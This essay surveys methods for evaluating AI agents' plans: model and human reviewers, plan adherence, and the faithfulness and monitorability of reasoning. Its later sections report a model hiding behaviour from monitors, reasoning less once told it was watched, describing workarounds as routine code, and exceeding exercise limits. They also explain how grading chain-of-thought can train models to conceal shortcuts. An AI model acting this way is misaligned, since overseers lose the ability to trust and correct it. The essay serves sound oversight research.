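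An evaluator should compare the plans from before and after the risk review. If the agent adds "Risk: data loss. Mitigation: take care when deleting the table" but leaves the deletion in step 3, the plan is as dangerous as before. It may even be more dangerous, because a hurried reviewer could read the note and assume somebody has dealt with the problem. For each serious risk, the evaluator can look for a new step, a different order, a check with a threshold or a workable fallback. Accepting the risk is sometimes reasonable, but the agent should openly state that choice so the user can object.

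### Rehearsing the plan

Testing the plan somewhere harmless can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. The agent could run every step of the database move on a test server, which would expose missing permissions, malformed commands and bad time estimates. A language model can instead predict the result of each step from a description of the system. This needs no test server, but the predictions may be wrong.

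A rehearsal on real software can also mislead. Suppose the agent tests the import with 1,000 records chosen at random, and 20 of the 40,000 records contain a character that makes the import stop. The sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 20 (0.975²⁰). Importing all 40,000 records would expose the problem, but the rehearsal still wouldn't include customers editing their records unless somebody simulated the edits. The test server may also be faster or slower than the real one, which matters when the plan allows only 10 minutes of downtime.

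Detecting random failures takes repeated rehearsals. If the import fails one time in ten, there is still about a 12% chance that 20 rehearsals in a row will all succeed.

Small error rates in a language model's predictions add up over a plan's steps, as they do over its constraints. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of predicting all 20 steps correctly is only about 54% if the errors are independent. The predictions are also based only on the model's description of the system, so if that description omits disk space, the model can't predict that a data import will stop because the disk is nearly full. If the same model wrote the plan, its predictions may well repeat the assumption that would make the plan fail.

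A simulation can also produce failures that would never happen in reality, so an agent that trusts it completely might abandon a sound plan. Where possible, the agent should check a predicted failure against the real system without changing anything, for example by reading the amount of free disk space.

### Comparing predicted failures with real ones

An evaluator could score foresight by asking the agent to predict how its plan might fail, with a probability for each failure, and then running the plan many times under varied conditions in a test environment. Someone who has not seen the predictions should sort the observed failures into types. The evaluator can then compare these with the predicted failures.

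Suppose the database plan fails in 20 of 100 runs. The import stops in 12 of them, customers' edits disappear in 6 and names come out garbled in 2. The agent had predicted a stopped import and a server crash, so it foresaw one of the three types of failure, which accounts for 60% of the failed runs. If a stopped import counts as 1 point of damage, lost edits as 10 and garbled names as 5, the agent foresaw 12 of the 82 points of damage, or about 15%. The weighted figure is more informative here because the agent missed the lost edits, which caused most of the damage.

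Penalising every prediction that doesn't come true would be a mistake, because a failure with a 1% chance per run has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, and warnings about rare disasters are often the most valuable. But with no penalty, the agent could list 200 failures and claim to have foreseen everything. The evaluator could limit the length of the list and also score the predicted probabilities. The Brier score averages (p − o)² over the runs, where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the failure happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the import stops in 12 of the 100 runs, a prediction of 12% scores 0.106, a prediction of 5% scores 0.111 and a prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

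The evaluator would also need to run the agent's original plan as well as the revised one. If the agent predicts that edits will disappear and adds a step to save them, the failure should stop happening, so a correct prediction would look like a false alarm. Running both versions lets the evaluator check whether the prediction was correct and, separately, whether the revision helped.

Devil's Advocate, PreFlect and TRIAD don't report such a score. The TRIAD experiments come closest, because the researchers planted the attacks and so knew what the guardrail should find, but they did not ask the agents to predict ordinary failures. Gallop and Bischoff compared the risks that teams of human planners named with problems from a real project. Because they used only one project, the comparison can't show how likely those problems were or whether the other risks the teams named were bad guesses.

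## Scoring a written plan with model judges and human reviewers

Often an evaluator has only the user's request, a list of tools and the text of the plan. If there is no formal model of the actions, no reference plan and no time for a rehearsal, a person or a model has to read the plan and grade it.

The plan-quality judge that Jia and colleagues built at Snowflake and Stanford is a well-documented example. It belongs to their Agent GPA framework, named after goal, plan and action. The judge's prompt sets out roughly this procedure:

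1. Find the plan. Look for sections labelled as a plan or, failing that, for planning passages in the agent's reasoning. Don't fill gaps with what the agent did later.
2. Ignore everything that happened after the agent wrote the plan.
3. Compare the plan with the request and the available tools. Look for steps that use a tool that doesn't exist, overlook a better one or search for something the agent already knows.
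4. List the plan's flaws, with reasons and references to the record.
5. Give a score from 0 to 3.

A plan scores 3 if its steps are clear, necessary, logical and feasible with the tools. It scores 0 if it lacks critical steps or cannot achieve the goal. This rubric doesn't cover irreversible actions or fallbacks, so a judge could treat the early deletion in the database plan as a minor ordering problem. A company would have to add its own criteria for such cases. The six error types from the Agent Planning Benchmark could also serve as a rubric. Sun and colleagues already have a model use them as a checklist to review its own plan before revising it.

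The judge should see only what the agent could see when it wrote the plan. If the agent replans partway through a task, that includes the errors and results that led to the new plan.

### Keeping hindsight out

Suppose the agent carries out the original database plan on two copies of the system. On one copy the import succeeds, and on the other it stops halfway and the records are lost. A judge that knows the results may be lenient in the first case and harsh in the second, even though the plan's quality was the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar problem among the known biases of model judges, which may overlook broken reasoning when the final answer is right.

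If a judge knows the result when it scores a plan, the score already reflects that result, so it also can't be used to test whether plan scores predict success. A judge that decides whether a plan may run won't know the result when it decides, so its accuracy with hindsight is a poor guide to how well it would do that job.

The Agent GPA prompt tells the judge not to mention any part of the execution, but the judge still receives the full record. TruLens, a software library, has judges for the same qualities. Its *Agentic Evaluations* describes plan quality as a judgement of the plan "before execution", but the example code also gives the judge the whole trace.

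Telling a judge to ignore something may not stop it from affecting the score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores left in a judge's context shifted its new scores. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect, though the researchers tested these remedies on only one combination of model and task. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database after a migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the run because of a false note from a supposed expert. The judge's score was 0.70 with the note and 0.99 without it.

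It is therefore safer to cut the record off where the agent finished the plan. The evaluator can also remove earlier scores, other reviewers' opinions and the name of the model that wrote the plan.

Asking for reasons helps because a developer can check them. For example, a developer can easily check "Step 3 deletes the old table before any copy exists" against the plan. But the stated reasons may leave out something that influenced the verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled one of two pieces of creative writing as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16%, and the judges' explanations generally did not acknowledge such labels.

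### How well the Agent GPA judge did

Jia and colleagues tested the judge on recorded runs of a research agent from Hugging Face that answers GAIA questions. Experts had already marked the errors in these runs. The researchers used 58 runs to develop their judges and 59 to test them. They assigned each error to one or more qualities, such as plan quality or tool selection. Few errors concerned plan quality, partly because tool selection had a separate judge.

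| | Development runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of all kinds | 289 | 281 |
| Plan-quality errors | 17 | 14 |
| Plan-quality errors that the judge caught | 15 | 10 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The test runs contained only 14 errors, so the recall of 0.71 is very uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.88. Recall may also have fallen because the prompt's examples came from the development runs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may not generalise well.

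The paper gives two explanations for the low precision. Plan-quality errors were rare in this dataset, and some of the false alarms may have been real errors that the experts had not marked.

The published figures don't fit the second explanation well. A precision of 0.37 means that 10 of the judge's 27 flags were correct and the other 17 were false alarms. The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.5%, which matches a calculation over only the 281 errors that the experts had marked: (281 − 4 − 17)/281. In that case, all 17 false alarms were real errors that the annotators had assigned to other qualities and the judge wrongly attributed to the plan. A developer who relied on the judge might rewrite a good plan when the fault was a badly formed tool call.

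A better explanation is that plan-quality errors were rare. The judge wrongly flagged only 17 of the 267 other errors, or about 6%, but there were 14 plan-quality errors to find, so false alarms still outnumbered correct flags. If this explanation is right, the precision figure doesn't show how often the judge would criticise a faultless plan.

A person also scored each run. When the researchers merged the two middle scores, the judge and the person agreed on 41 of the 59 test runs (69.5%). On the original four-point scale, they were within one point on 57 runs. Cohen's kappa was 0.50, the lowest of the six qualities. Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the task rather than the judge, since the reported agreement between human graders was only 0.67 across all six qualities.

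The judge also gave the same records different scores on different runs. Over five runs, its alpha was 0.63, again the lowest of the six. Jia and colleagues then used OpenEvolve, a program that generates variants of a prompt and keeps the most successful ones. The resulting prompts had more detailed scoring criteria, and alpha rose to 0.81. But the program selected prompts only for low variation between runs, so the higher alpha doesn't show that the judge became more accurate.

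Another method automatically rewrote the judge's prompt to catch more errors. On the test runs, a generic prompt caught 33% of the plan-quality errors, a hand-written prompt with examples caught 52%, and the automatically rewritten prompt caught 76%. The difference between the last two is about three errors. In these comparisons, a language model decided whether the judge had caught each error. It was stricter than people, who had scored the same hand-written prompt at 71%.

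The evidence is better for giving each quality its own judge. Together, the six judges caught 95% of the errors in the test runs, while a single judge looking for every kind of error caught 55%. Part of the gap may arise because six judges raise more flags than one.

All the plan-quality results come from one agent and one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Jia and colleagues also studied a coding agent and a data-analysis agent but did not score their plans, because the records contained no plans.

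### When there is no visible plan

Many agents leave no plan in the record, and scoring tools differ in how they handle this. The Agent GPA prompt tells the judge to write "I cannot find a plan" in that case, but it also requires a score from 0 to 3, so a program that reads only the score could miss the warning.

DeepEval, a software library for testing language-model applications, looks for a plan in the agent's reasoning and has a model score how well it fits the task. An agent with no visible plan passes with the highest possible score, 1, according to the metric's documentation page, *Plan Quality*. DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* describes the same rule for the library's measure of whether the agent followed its plan. The rule may exist to avoid penalising agents for simple tasks that need no plan, but it can badly distort an average score.

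Let q be the average score of the visible plans and m the share of runs without one. The reported average is then

(1 − m) × q + m

which is too high by m × (1 − q). The worse the visible plans are, the more the missing ones raise the average.

Suppose an agent shows a plan in 60 of 100 runs, and those plans average 0.55. The other 40 runs get a score of 1, so the reported average is 0.73. A competitor that shows a plan in all 100 runs and averages 0.70 would rank lower, although its visible plans are better. If the first agent's developers then changed its settings so that all 100 plans were visible, and the newly visible ones also averaged 0.55, its score would fall to 0.55 even though its planning was no worse. Training an agent to maximise this score would reward it for hiding its plans.

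The pass rate has the same problem. If half of the 60 visible plans reach DeepEval's default threshold of 0.5, the tool reports that 70 of the 100 runs passed.

DeepEval warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the record doesn't show the agent's planning. But a user who sees only the average of 0.73 would have no reason to suspect this. Scoring missing plans as 0 would not help, because the average would drop to 0.33 and mostly measure how often the agent shows a plan.

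It is better to report both the share of runs with a visible plan (60% here) and the average score of those plans (0.55). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, which would keep missing plans out of the average. That average may still not represent the 40 runs without a visible plan, because an agent may write plans mainly for difficult tasks. When the score decides whether an agent may act, a missing plan should stop the agent or send the case to a person.

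### Judges' preferences for length, style and their own output

Recent results vary on whether model judges favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on chat answers and found a length bias below 0.011 for all of them, much smaller than in studies from 2023. The paper cautions that it used only one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of them. Three of its five judges, including Llama, clearly preferred the longer versions, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

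Neither result comes from plans, where extra length is often useful. A database plan that verifies the copy and includes a fallback is longer than one that does neither, so penalising plans for length alone would be a mistake. An evaluator could instead add uninformative sentences to some plans and check whether the judge's scores change.

Style can also influence a judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway both language models and people, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that judges often prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong. This is especially concerning for plans, because a model can write a well-organised, confident plan without checking whether it would work.

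Judges may also favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could check, so each verdict was objectively right or wrong. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written the answer themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

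Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a model judge from favouring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with other judges' rankings of the same answers, which separates bias from real differences in quality. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did, and hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias. A judge may prefer answers that resemble what it would have written, even when it doesn't know who wrote them.

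There is less evidence on plans, but it is more reassuring: Gemini 3 Pro showed little sign of favouring its own plans in the Agent Planning Benchmark. Still, a model that both writes and judges a plan may make the same mistake twice. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of plan evaluation that used one model to prepare plans, simulate users and review results, acknowledges this risk. The study hid the plan's text and the executing model's identity from the reviewer, but this can't remove a blind spot that the planner and reviewer share. A judge from another model family is less likely to share it.

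### What people notice in a plan

The available studies give little reason to rely on people to catch what model judges miss. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and all were asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct result.

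The first column of figures below covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The other columns give the plans' average quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after two groups, with 121 people in total, edited them.

| Task | Plan | Trusted it | Quality before editing | Quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
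| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, these 127 people trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, about 87% of the time. Their trust in a flawed plan was sometimes justified. The flawed credit card plan, for example, led to the correct result in 78% of cases when the assistant worked without human involvement. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because 84% of these participants trusted it but it never worked without editing.

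The plan had an easily missed flaw: it put the two transactions the user wanted in a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan only had to split the step, but success rose only from 0% to between 10% and 13%.

In the study by He and colleagues, editing made the correct plans worse. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and some people may have removed details that the assistant needed. People who took part in planning also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

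The participants were online workers using an unfamiliar tool, so an engineer reviewing a database plan would probably do better. The assistant also used an old model, and a newer one might not have made the same mistakes. But the flaws that remain in a better model's plans may be harder to see, since those plans are usually more plausible.

Asking people the right questions might make them more careful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft based on it. The researchers had put one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before their final assessment, one group identified an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or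 failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty responses, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions, so the evidence that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants also considered the what-if questions more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted the most faulty responses.

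In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was significantly less accurate than the group without questions, although its unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four. The order of all four groups is reversed, and so is the difference between tasks with and without errors. These reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case the questions about assumptions worked better than the unadjusted comparison suggests. But Ghosh and colleagues present it as an analysis of accuracy, so it is hard to know what to conclude.

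Having the software list the assumptions may be less useful than asking people to find them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When shown a detailed display of its steps, they missed small errors that had serious effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The added confidence could be harmful if it leads someone to approve an irreversible step.

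### How coding agents present plans for approval

In plan mode, coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI usually show the user a plan in ordinary language. Some developers write the plan with the agent rather than just approving it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers put a lot of effort into these plans and then sometimes checked the plan instead of the finished code. This saves time but assumes the agent will follow the plan.

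An approval screen can also show users which decisions they still have to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent checks its plan for ambiguities before carrying it out. If an important choice is still open, the agent asks the user before starting any work that depends on the answer. For the database move, it could ask whether a few minutes without edits count as downtime. A specific question is easier to answer well than a general request to approve five steps.

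GitLab, which makes software for developers, is considering a score for whether a plan is ready for its coding agent. Its design note *Plan readiness scoring* (2026), last updated in April, suggests that the score might depend on whether the plan fills in every section of a template, includes acceptance criteria and leaves any decisions open. GitLab had not yet decided which of these to use, whether a language model would calculate the score or whether a low score would block the agent. Open decisions are worth flagging, but a completed template shows little about whether the plan is safe. The original database plan could fill in every section and still delete the old table in step 3.

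## Whether the stated plan is the one the agent follows

Approving a plan for the database move protects the customer records only if the agent follows it. Suppose the repaired plan is to verify the copy, switch the application over and only then delete the old table. An evaluator who approves it could still be misled in three ways. The agent might delete the table early. The agent might have chosen the plan because of something its reasoning never mentions, such as an old comment in a configuration file. Or the reasoning might mention the comment, but the model's developer might show the evaluator only a summary that leaves it out.

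### How often agents keep to their declared steps

Oota and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (134 tasks in a simulated household), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), WebArena (204 tasks on websites) and SWE-bench Verified (500 repairs to real software). In one condition, the model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan and then received it in its prompt during an ordinary ReAct loop, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

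A program then compared each plan with the recorded actions:

1. Remove any text that doesn't call for an action.
2. Match each remaining step to the agent's actions, using rules written for that benchmark.
3. Count the plan as followed if every step has a match and the matches come in the declared order.

The program allows extra actions between the steps. An agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine could search two countertops first. The program also doesn't check whether an action worked.

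The table shows the share of plans that the agents followed by this standard.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the benchmarks other than WebArena, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%.

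Agents followed short plans far more often than long ones. On Mind2Web, Qwen followed 62.4% of its plans with up to three steps, 31.5% of those with four or five, 17.9% of those with six or seven and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable because missing one step counts as not following the plan. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step as planned, it would follow 51% of three-step plans (0.8³) but only 13% of nine-step plans (0.8⁹). Agents were also limited to 24 actions, which a long plan is more likely to use up. The decline therefore doesn't prove that agents follow each step less reliably in a long plan, but it suggests that an approved ten-step plan is a poor guide to the exact sequence of actions that will follow.

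Agents were especially unlikely to follow plans that divided the work into subgoals, each with its own subtasks. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 0.8% of these plans, compared with 49.4% of its step-by-step plans. But the plans with subgoals averaged 10 steps and the others 4.3, so length may explain much of the difference.

Some of the departures weren't faults. One household plan gave one route in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato on the countertop has no reason to complete the fridge route. Oota and colleagues warn that such plans aren't comparable with ordered lists, and the models rarely wrote them. Step-by-step plans are a bigger problem because they are common and, by the study's definition, let the agent revise later steps after each result. An agent could therefore do what it had declared and still fail the check.

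People also found it hard to decide whether an agent had followed its plan. Two annotators read 100 of the household trajectories and agreed on 71, for a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. The program therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. The percentages in the table are therefore rough. Those for software repairs may be rougher still, because the annotators checked only household tasks, where each action is a short command.

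### Enforcing the plan

The harness that Oota and colleagues built enforces the order of the plan's steps. One executor runs the whole plan without changing it. Another carries out one step at a time and can revise the remaining steps after each result. A third splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The table shows how many tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved with each executor, and how many it solved when the plan was only in the prompt.

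| Benchmark | Plan only in the prompt | Fixed plan | Plan revised after each step | Subgoals for workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% |

The table leaves out the search executor. It carries out several plans per task (more than three on average) before a judge picks the best result, so it is unsuitable for live records. It produced the study's headline gain on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%. Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, since three ordinary ReAct attempts with the same judge reached only 52.6%.

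Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from how the agent executes the plan. This is probably right, but most of those gains don't seem to come from sticking to the plan. The fixed-plan executor enforces the plan most directly. With DeepSeek, it added 7.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and about 1 on SWE-bench and Mind2Web, but lost 10 on WebArena. The executor with workers did much better on three of the benchmarks, but it also made more calls to the model and divided the work differently.

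Enforcing the order doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's plans with subgoals contained 13.7 units of work on average, and the agent completed only 2.0 of them. It completed the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks, yet this executor had the highest success rate on the benchmark. Either the agent didn't need most of the planned units or the count missed work that it did under another heading. An unfinished plan can do harm in other cases. If the database agent ran out of time after blocking customers' changes, it would leave them locked out, whereas stopping during the import would do little damage.

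Enforcement helps an evaluator mainly by giving approval a definite effect. If the approved plan puts the verification before the deletion, the harness can block any deletion until it has recorded a successful verification. But a harness that enforced the agent's original plan would also enforce the deletion in step 3. And if a step says only "clean the addresses", the harness has no basis for rejecting a service in the US.

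### When an agent should depart from its plan

Whether an agent should stick to its plan depends on what it learns along the way. Revising the plan after each step beat following a fixed plan in seven of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, and did worse in the other five. All three models did better with revision on ALFWorld, where the agent doesn't know at the start, for example, which cupboard holds the mug. On SWE-bench, however, Qwen and Gemma solved 6 to 8 percentage points more tasks with a fixed plan. DeepSeek did at least slightly better with revision on all four benchmarks, so models may also differ in how well they revise plans.

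In the database move, the clearest reason to depart from the plan would be a failed verification. If the agent still deleted the old table because the plan listed deletion next, it would destroy the only complete copy. Some other departures hardly matter, such as reading a log, retrying a failed connection or swapping two steps that don't depend on each other. The evaluator needs to review the plan again before the agent acts on a change that sends data somewhere new, adds a step the agent can't undo or uses more of the downtime or the budget.

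It is hard to score adherence without penalising good revisions. In the study, the judge is instructed to compare the agent's actions with the new version of the plan if the agent explicitly revises it. This is fair to an agent that learns something, but it also lets an agent earn full marks by rewriting its plan to fit whatever it is about to do. An evaluator can limit this by saving every version of the plan, with the time and reason for each change, and checking that each revision came before the action it permits.

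Agents may also depart from a plan because they no longer have the reasons for it. By default, the harness in this study removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, so an agent halfway through a task could see the plan but not the reasoning behind it. An agent that sees only "verify the copy" might skip that step when time is short. Adding "because the deletion can't be undone" might prevent this, though the study didn't test it.

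### Testing whether the reasoning is complete

Even an agent that follows its plan exactly may have chosen it for reasons that its reasoning text doesn't include. Researchers test for this by planting an influence whose effect they can measure. Anthropic applied this kind of test to reasoning models in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
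2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 9 of those cases. Its faithfulness on this test is 9/30, or 30%. But models sometimes change their answers even without a hint. If the model would have switched to the same option on 5 questions without one, the hint caused only about 25 of the switches, and the rate could be as high as 9/25, or 36%.

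An evaluator could run the same test on plans. For the database move, the planted hint could be a comment in a configuration file saying that the last administrator always deleted old tables first. If the agent now plans an early deletion but gives only disk space as the reason, its stated reasoning omits what changed the plan.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on reasoning models from several families. Faithfulness varied substantially between models, so a good result for one model is little reason to trust another. In every family, models were less faithful about hints that relied on social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for plan evaluation because users often say which approach they prefer, and an agent may follow that preference but give technical reasons for its choice.

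The models also acknowledged some hints in their reasoning but not in their answers. *Lie to Me* describes this as suppression and compares it to models behaving differently when they are monitored. A less worrying explanation is that answers are much shorter than the reasoning and have to leave most of it out. Either way, a stated plan is part of the answer, so an evaluator who reads only the plan may miss an influence that the reasoning would have revealed.

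A hint test covers only the influences its designers thought to plant. A model's explanations might reliably mention hints about exam questions but still omit other influences, such as a preference for tools that were common in its training data.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Newer models don't necessarily have more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, acknowledges that it is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can tell what a model is doing. It is related to faithfulness but easier to measure, because the monitor only has to be right about the model's behaviour.

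OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or which steps it took. The monitor is given only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score is the share of cases with the behaviour that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without the behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no cases.

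Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the pattern in *Lie to Me*. Evaluators should therefore read both the plan and the reasoning when they can.

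A plan's wording can also hide a problem even when no step is left out. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a restriction. Similarly, a database plan could list "free up space on the old server" instead of "delete the old table".

Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In other tests, Astra could sometimes hide unwanted behaviour from monitors when told to, and in one case it reasoned less after learning only that a monitor would read its reasoning. OpenAI notes that most of this evidence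 comes from tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

An agent may mention a limit in its reasoning and still exceed it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises and examined a subset of runs in which Astra was more likely to exceed the exercises' limits. Astra considered those limits in its reasoning in all of these runs, but often exceeded them anyway. It may have done so partly because it suspected that the targets were simulated, which UK AISI is still investigating. An evaluator who reads "must not delete before verifying" in an agent's reasoning should still check the order of the steps.

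### Tasks that need written reasoning

An agent's reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o was very effective at detecting when a more capable model was cheating on coding tasks. It did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Before an agent starts work, there are no actions to check, so its reasoning may be the only evidence besides the plan itself.

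Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. For a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so the text contains at least part of the work. When the model could have answered immediately, the reasoning may be a justification that had no effect on the answer.

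OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to secretly solve maths problems while it worked on a coding task. The researchers chose problems that Astra could solve only with long written reasoning. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else.

Models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem Astra and Sol could each solve without it, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. If planning follows the same trend, written reasoning will first become less informative about simple plans.

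A strong model could probably write the five-line database plan without any reasoning. It would be more likely to need written calculations to choose between dozens of schedules with different prices, durations and dependencies. An evaluator who can run the model could test whether the plan depends on the reasoning by changing the import time in the reasoning from 25 minutes to 5 and letting the model continue from there. If the plan stays the same when a faster import should have changed it, the reasoning about time probably didn't determine the plan.

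### How training can weaken reasoning as evidence

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever earned it a high reward. Suppose the grader reads the model's reasoning and lowers the reward whenever it mentions an improper shortcut. The model can then raise its reward either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the grader can't tell which it has done.

Suppose an agent takes an improper shortcut in 10% of its runs and mentions it in its reasoning in 80% of those. If the agent mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. Now suppose that training leaves the shortcuts as common as before but reduces the mentions from 80% to 10%. That chance rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.90), or about 9%. The reasoning looks better than it did before training, but an evaluator who reads it and finds no shortcut learns almost nothing,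 because the chance was already 10% before reading.

For this reason, OpenAI aims to keep the reasoning hidden from the automated graders it uses in training, but it has disclosed that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis, which found the evidence on these particular incidents fairly reassuring.

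Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that the reasoning became less honest, since that depends on whether the reasoning affected the reward.

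Hiding the reasoning from graders may also not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, yet the reasoning became harder to monitor, and Astra's control over it increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why. Training that rewards only results favours whatever reasoning leads to good results, whether or not a reader can follow it.

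*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should instead train reasoning to be informative. Its method, which concentrates on the least informative reasoning texts, improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, both by monitors that read the reasoning and by probes that read the model's internal activations. This is compatible with the case for hiding reasoning from ordinary graders. A model can earn a reward for good-looking reasoning by leaving things out, but that is harder when the reasoning must help a monitor make correct predictions. The model could still learn to satisfy one particular monitor, so the real test is whether its reasoning also helps with questions that weren't part of the training.

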